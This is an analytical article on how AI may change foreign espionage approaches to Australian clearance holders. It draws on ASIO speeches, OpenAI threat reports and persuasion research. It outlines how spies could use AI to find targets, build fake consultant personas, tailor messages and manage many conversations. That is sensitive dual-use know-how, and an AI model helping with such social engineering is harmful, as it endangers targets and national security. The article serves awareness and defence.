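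People who have already replied to a spy, or even taken money, still have good reason to come forward. In the case Burgess described in June 2026, the clearance holder had written two paid reports, but Burgess credited him with helping ASIO and did not mention any charge.

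## What AI changes

Burgess made his main predictions about AI and espionage in an address to the National Press Club on 24 April 2024. Burgess (2024) called AI "HOT: equal parts Hype, Opportunity and Threat". The hype was the gap between what AI could do and what its promoters claimed. The opportunity was the benefit he expected across society, from the economy to health care. The threat was that the same productivity gains would help people who wanted to harm Australia.

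Three of Burgess's predictions about AI are relevant to how spies approach clearance holders. He expected AI to increase the volume of espionage. He thought it would "likely empower much more bespoke, personalised social engineering", whereas the A-team had sent everyone much the same pitch. Social engineering means deceiving a person, rather than breaking into a computer, to get information or access. He also said AI would help adversaries search large data sets for weaknesses in people, as well as in software and infrastructure.

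AI would also give governments more reason to spy. Burgess said they would want more personal data to help build their own AI, and would try harder to steal the secrets of rival AI. An engineer at an AI company could therefore become a target without ever holding a clearance. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at the American research organisation RAND, wants American spies to learn enough about AI to recognise valuable information. He adds that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, which a recruiter can appeal to.

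Two months before the Press Club address, Burgess described the A-team's method, which did not involve AI, as "low-cost, low-risk, low-effort". These approaches were therefore already easy to make without AI, but AI could make them easy to tailor.

A spy service used to have to choose between reaching many people and writing well to a few, but AI removes much of the need to choose. If the hypothetical team that sends 50,000 messages a year spent 30 seconds pasting a standard text into each one, the work would take about 420 hours. If an officer instead spent half an hour studying each person and writing to them individually, it would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for 12 or 13 people.

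### What Burgess has said since

In his February 2025 threat assessment, Burgess said that advances in technology would enable espionage and foreign interference. He singled out AI and "deeper online pools of personal data", which foreign services could collect and analyse. This was again a forecast, part of ASIO's outlook to 2030. He compared forecasting to charting changes in the climate rather than predicting a particular storm, so he gave no figure to check later.

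Burgess made his next major remarks on the subject on 12 November 2025, at a forum held by ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator. News coverage makes it sound as though he described something already happening. In *Australia's top spy calls out China for sabotage threat*, McKay wrote for the news agency AAP that AI "is fuelling an increase in both espionage" and the potential for sabotage, but the article does not quote Burgess saying this.

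In the long quotations in Dougherty's *‘Everything, Everywhere, All at Once’* (2025), Burgess links AI only to sabotage. He said that AI and other technology, along with capabilities for sale or hire online, made it easy for regimes to get the tools they needed for sabotage. He may have linked AI to espionage elsewhere in the speech, but a paraphrase is weak evidence that ASIO had moved from expecting AI-assisted spying to seeing it.

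In that speech, Burgess reported as fact that foreign intelligence services had been "aggressively targeting customer data" and that some had tried to buy sensitive sets of personal data. He had said AI would help adversaries exploit this kind of data, but in the passages Dougherty quotes, he did not say that anyone had used AI on it.

In the June 2026 assessment, which Gunaratna reproduces, Burgess mentioned AI only as a tool that ASIO was "aggressively adopting". He did not mention it when he described the fake consultant who asked a clearance holder about AUKUS. He also said that, besides using networking sites, foreign services were targeting AUKUS with "less scaled but more sophisticated techniques". ASIO therefore expects mass messaging to be only part of the threat to Australia's most sensitive defence project.

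Burgess did not report an AI-assisted approach to a clearance holder in any of these speeches, and ASIO does not seem to have reported one elsewhere in public. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against the forecast than it may seem, because someone who receives a fluent message cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. ASIO might not know either unless it could see the spy's side of the conversation. ASIO may also know of cases it has kept secret.

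### Which parts of the work AI can do

**Searching profiles.** A networking site's search box already finds people who write "NV2" beside their job title, so AI is more useful for finding those who don't. Most of the 35,000 profiles that ASIO counted in 2025 did not declare a clearance, and someone had to read them to see what they revealed. A language model can read thousands of job histories, pick out those that suggest submarine work and compare them with other data about the same people.

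A person still has to decide which secrets are worth pursuing and judge whether a promising target is genuine. The A-team's leader misjudged a target when he tried to groom an ASIO officer.

To be believable, a fake consultant needs a biography, a history of posts and an employer with some public presence. AI can quickly produce the text and pictures for all of these. People still have to arrange payments and attend any in-person meetings.

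The closest documented match to a fake consultancy is an operation that OpenAI calls "VAGue Focus". *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) classes it as social engineering combined with an influence operation, a covert attempt to sway opinion. OpenAI found that the operators had used ChatGPT to write messages from supposed employees of three organisations, one called "Visionary Advisory Group". They also generated posts and biographies that matched accounts on X, some posing as journalists and geopolitical analysts. The operators described the three organisations as fronts for collecting and analysing intelligence.

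This is good evidence that people who said they were gathering intelligence have used AI to create the kind of cover Burgess described. It doesn't show that they recruited anyone, and most of what they generated was for social media. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025) reports that four of the campaigns OpenAI exposed in that report appeared to come from China, and that their work included social engineering. TechRepublic's *New OpenAI Report* (2025) says most of the campaigns attracted little engagement. That is close to failure for propaganda, but recruitment could still succeed because it may take only one reply.

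AI saves the most labour in writing the messages, because it can fit each one to its reader and correct a foreign writer's English. Criminals already use AI this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud network that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The fraudsters began by replying to the men's social media posts about golf. Other groups sent fake recruitment messages.

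OpenAI thought that the messages these groups wrote with ChatGPT might be more engaging and "less obviously non-native" than those in traditional scams. It gave no reply rates for either, so the cases show that fraudsters value personal, fluent messages, but not how much better those messages work. A spy would also need a pretext that leads to the information they want. Golf may start a conversation with a submarine engineer, but it doesn't lead naturally to a question about reactors.

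An intelligence officer who grooms dozens of people online has to remember what each of them said and which persona each one knows. AI can draft the replies, keep the notes and answer at any hour. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They used ChatGPT to sort lists of usernames and asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Their aim was propaganda, but running many fake recruiters would involve much the same work.

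Mulligan suggests that an officer could give a model a target's social media posts and the service's own files before a meeting, and get advice on which topics to avoid, what objections to expect and even how to dress. The officer would still have to choose when to offer money for inside information, because a target who is asked too early may go to a security manager. Mulligan's article is about what American case officers should do, and he makes few claims about what any service does now.

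**Judging the answers.** A model can translate a report, summarise it and check it against public sources, but it can't establish that a secret is true when the only evidence is the seller's word. AI also makes secrets harder to verify. Mulligan warns that people who want a spy's money can have a model invent plausible intelligence, with photographs and documents to support it.

Alexander Csergo gave his handlers fake and plagiarised reports. With AI, many more people could do the same with little effort. An intelligence service that recruited 50 strangers online might receive 50 fluent reports and be unable to tell which contained anything real.

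Mulligan mentions a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, using facial movements, gaze and head position. He expects it to be less accurate in the field, and it would not work on a text conversation because it needs to see the person's face. Of the five tasks, only this one may see AI harm a foreign spy service as much as it helps.

### Persuading a donor and recruiting a source

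There is now little doubt that AI can persuade people as well as a skilled human can, at least in short written conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers.

The canvassers are the most useful comparison because they persuade strangers for a living. The researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British firm, each of whom had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers moved people's views by 6.9 percentage points on average. AI moved views by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), so it was nearly twice as effective.

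People can change a stated opinion without giving anything up, so the researchers ran another experiment in which AI and canvassers from the same firm asked people to give real money to charity. AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. Afterwards, the people it had spoken to rated it on 14 items covering seven possible reasons for giving, including emotion, anticipated regret, escalating commitment and concrete information about what a donation would achieve.

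Recruiting a spy differs from this in almost every respect. Giving to charity is legal, most people approve of it, and the donor makes one decision that they can tell anyone about. A clearance holder who sells secrets risks prison, has to deceive colleagues for months or years, and has had training that warns against this kind of offer. The recruiter also has to hide who the client is and why they want the information, which makes it harder to persuade someone than it is for a fundraiser, who can give true facts about what the money will do.

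The experiment is more relevant to the start of an approach than to later stages. "Sophy" first asked "Ian" to do some part-time consulting. That request is small, legal and attractive, so it is closer to asking for a donation than to asking for treason. If AI persuades more people to agree to such requests, spies will have more people to whom they can later make the serious offer. The success rate of that later offer may not rise by the same factor.

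The average effect of persuasion also matters less to a spy service than to a charity. Persuasion that shifts a whole population's views by a few points may have no effect on the one person in a thousand who was going to agree anyway. AI may be more useful to a spy service for finding that person, someone in debt or bitter about a lost promotion, than for persuading the other 999. Burgess's remark about searching data sets for vulnerable people points to this use, but the persuasion experiments did not test it.

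### Defending against better messages

Burgess told the Press Club that the best defence against an adversary's AI was possibly AI. He said ASIO had used it for several years to find patterns and relationships in minutes or hours that would otherwise take weeks or months. He promised that the work would "always be human-led" and subject to strict ethical controls. Burgess (2018), in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI Artificial Intelligence Master Class*, called himself "an enthusiastic amateur" who had explored neural networks earlier in his career.

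ASIO can only use AI to search material it can read. In the same Press Club address, Burgess said encryption damaged intelligence coverage in virtually all of ASIO's priority counter-espionage cases. Fake recruiters try to move their targets to encrypted apps, so ASIO will often depend on the target to report the conversation, however good its AI is.

Networking sites can see things that the recipient of a message can't, such as how many strangers an account contacts and whether other accounts behave the same way. An intelligence service that uses AI to send 200 messages a day therefore makes itself easier for a site to catch, even if the AI varies the wording. If the service instead uses AI to write ten excellent messages a week, the site has very little to notice. Burgess's comments about personalised approaches are a reason to worry about this second use.

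AI companies can also close the accounts of people who misuse their products, as OpenAI did, but they see only what happens on their own services. A spy can run a freely available model on a private computer, and no company will see what it writes, so nobody can tell from OpenAI's cases how common such misuse is.

Clumsy English used to help expose fake recruiters, because many were writing in a foreign language. AI removes that clue at almost no cost. The vague offers that ASIO's campaign warns about may also become rarer.

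A recruiter who had clearly read someone's work used to be more likely to be serious, because such personal attention took effort. Mulligan offers a simple model of why that no longer holds, in which a message is the sum of one part that depends on whether a claim is true and another that is pure persuasion. The reader sees only the total, so as AI makes the persuasive part larger, the reader should let the message change their mind less. Mulligan concludes that people may have to place less trust in anything they don't hear in person.

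The better warning signs are those a spy can't remove by writing well, such as requests for inside information or secrecy. Calling the company's publicly listed number may also expose a fake client. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, published in October 2026, warns that AI is rapidly transforming cyber threats, and its advice includes reviewing privacy settings and using multi-factor authentication. Tighter privacy settings give a spy less information for personalising messages. Multi-factor authentication protects an account from thieves, but it doesn't stop the account's owner from choosing to reply to a spy posing as a consultant.

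At the Press Club, Burgess was asked whether federal public servants were ready for AI to scale up foreign interference. The Canberra Times reported that he said they were probably "more aware" of such threats than other Australians because they handle classified information. That is likely true, but they learned what to look for from approaches like the A-team's, in which the messages were all much the same.
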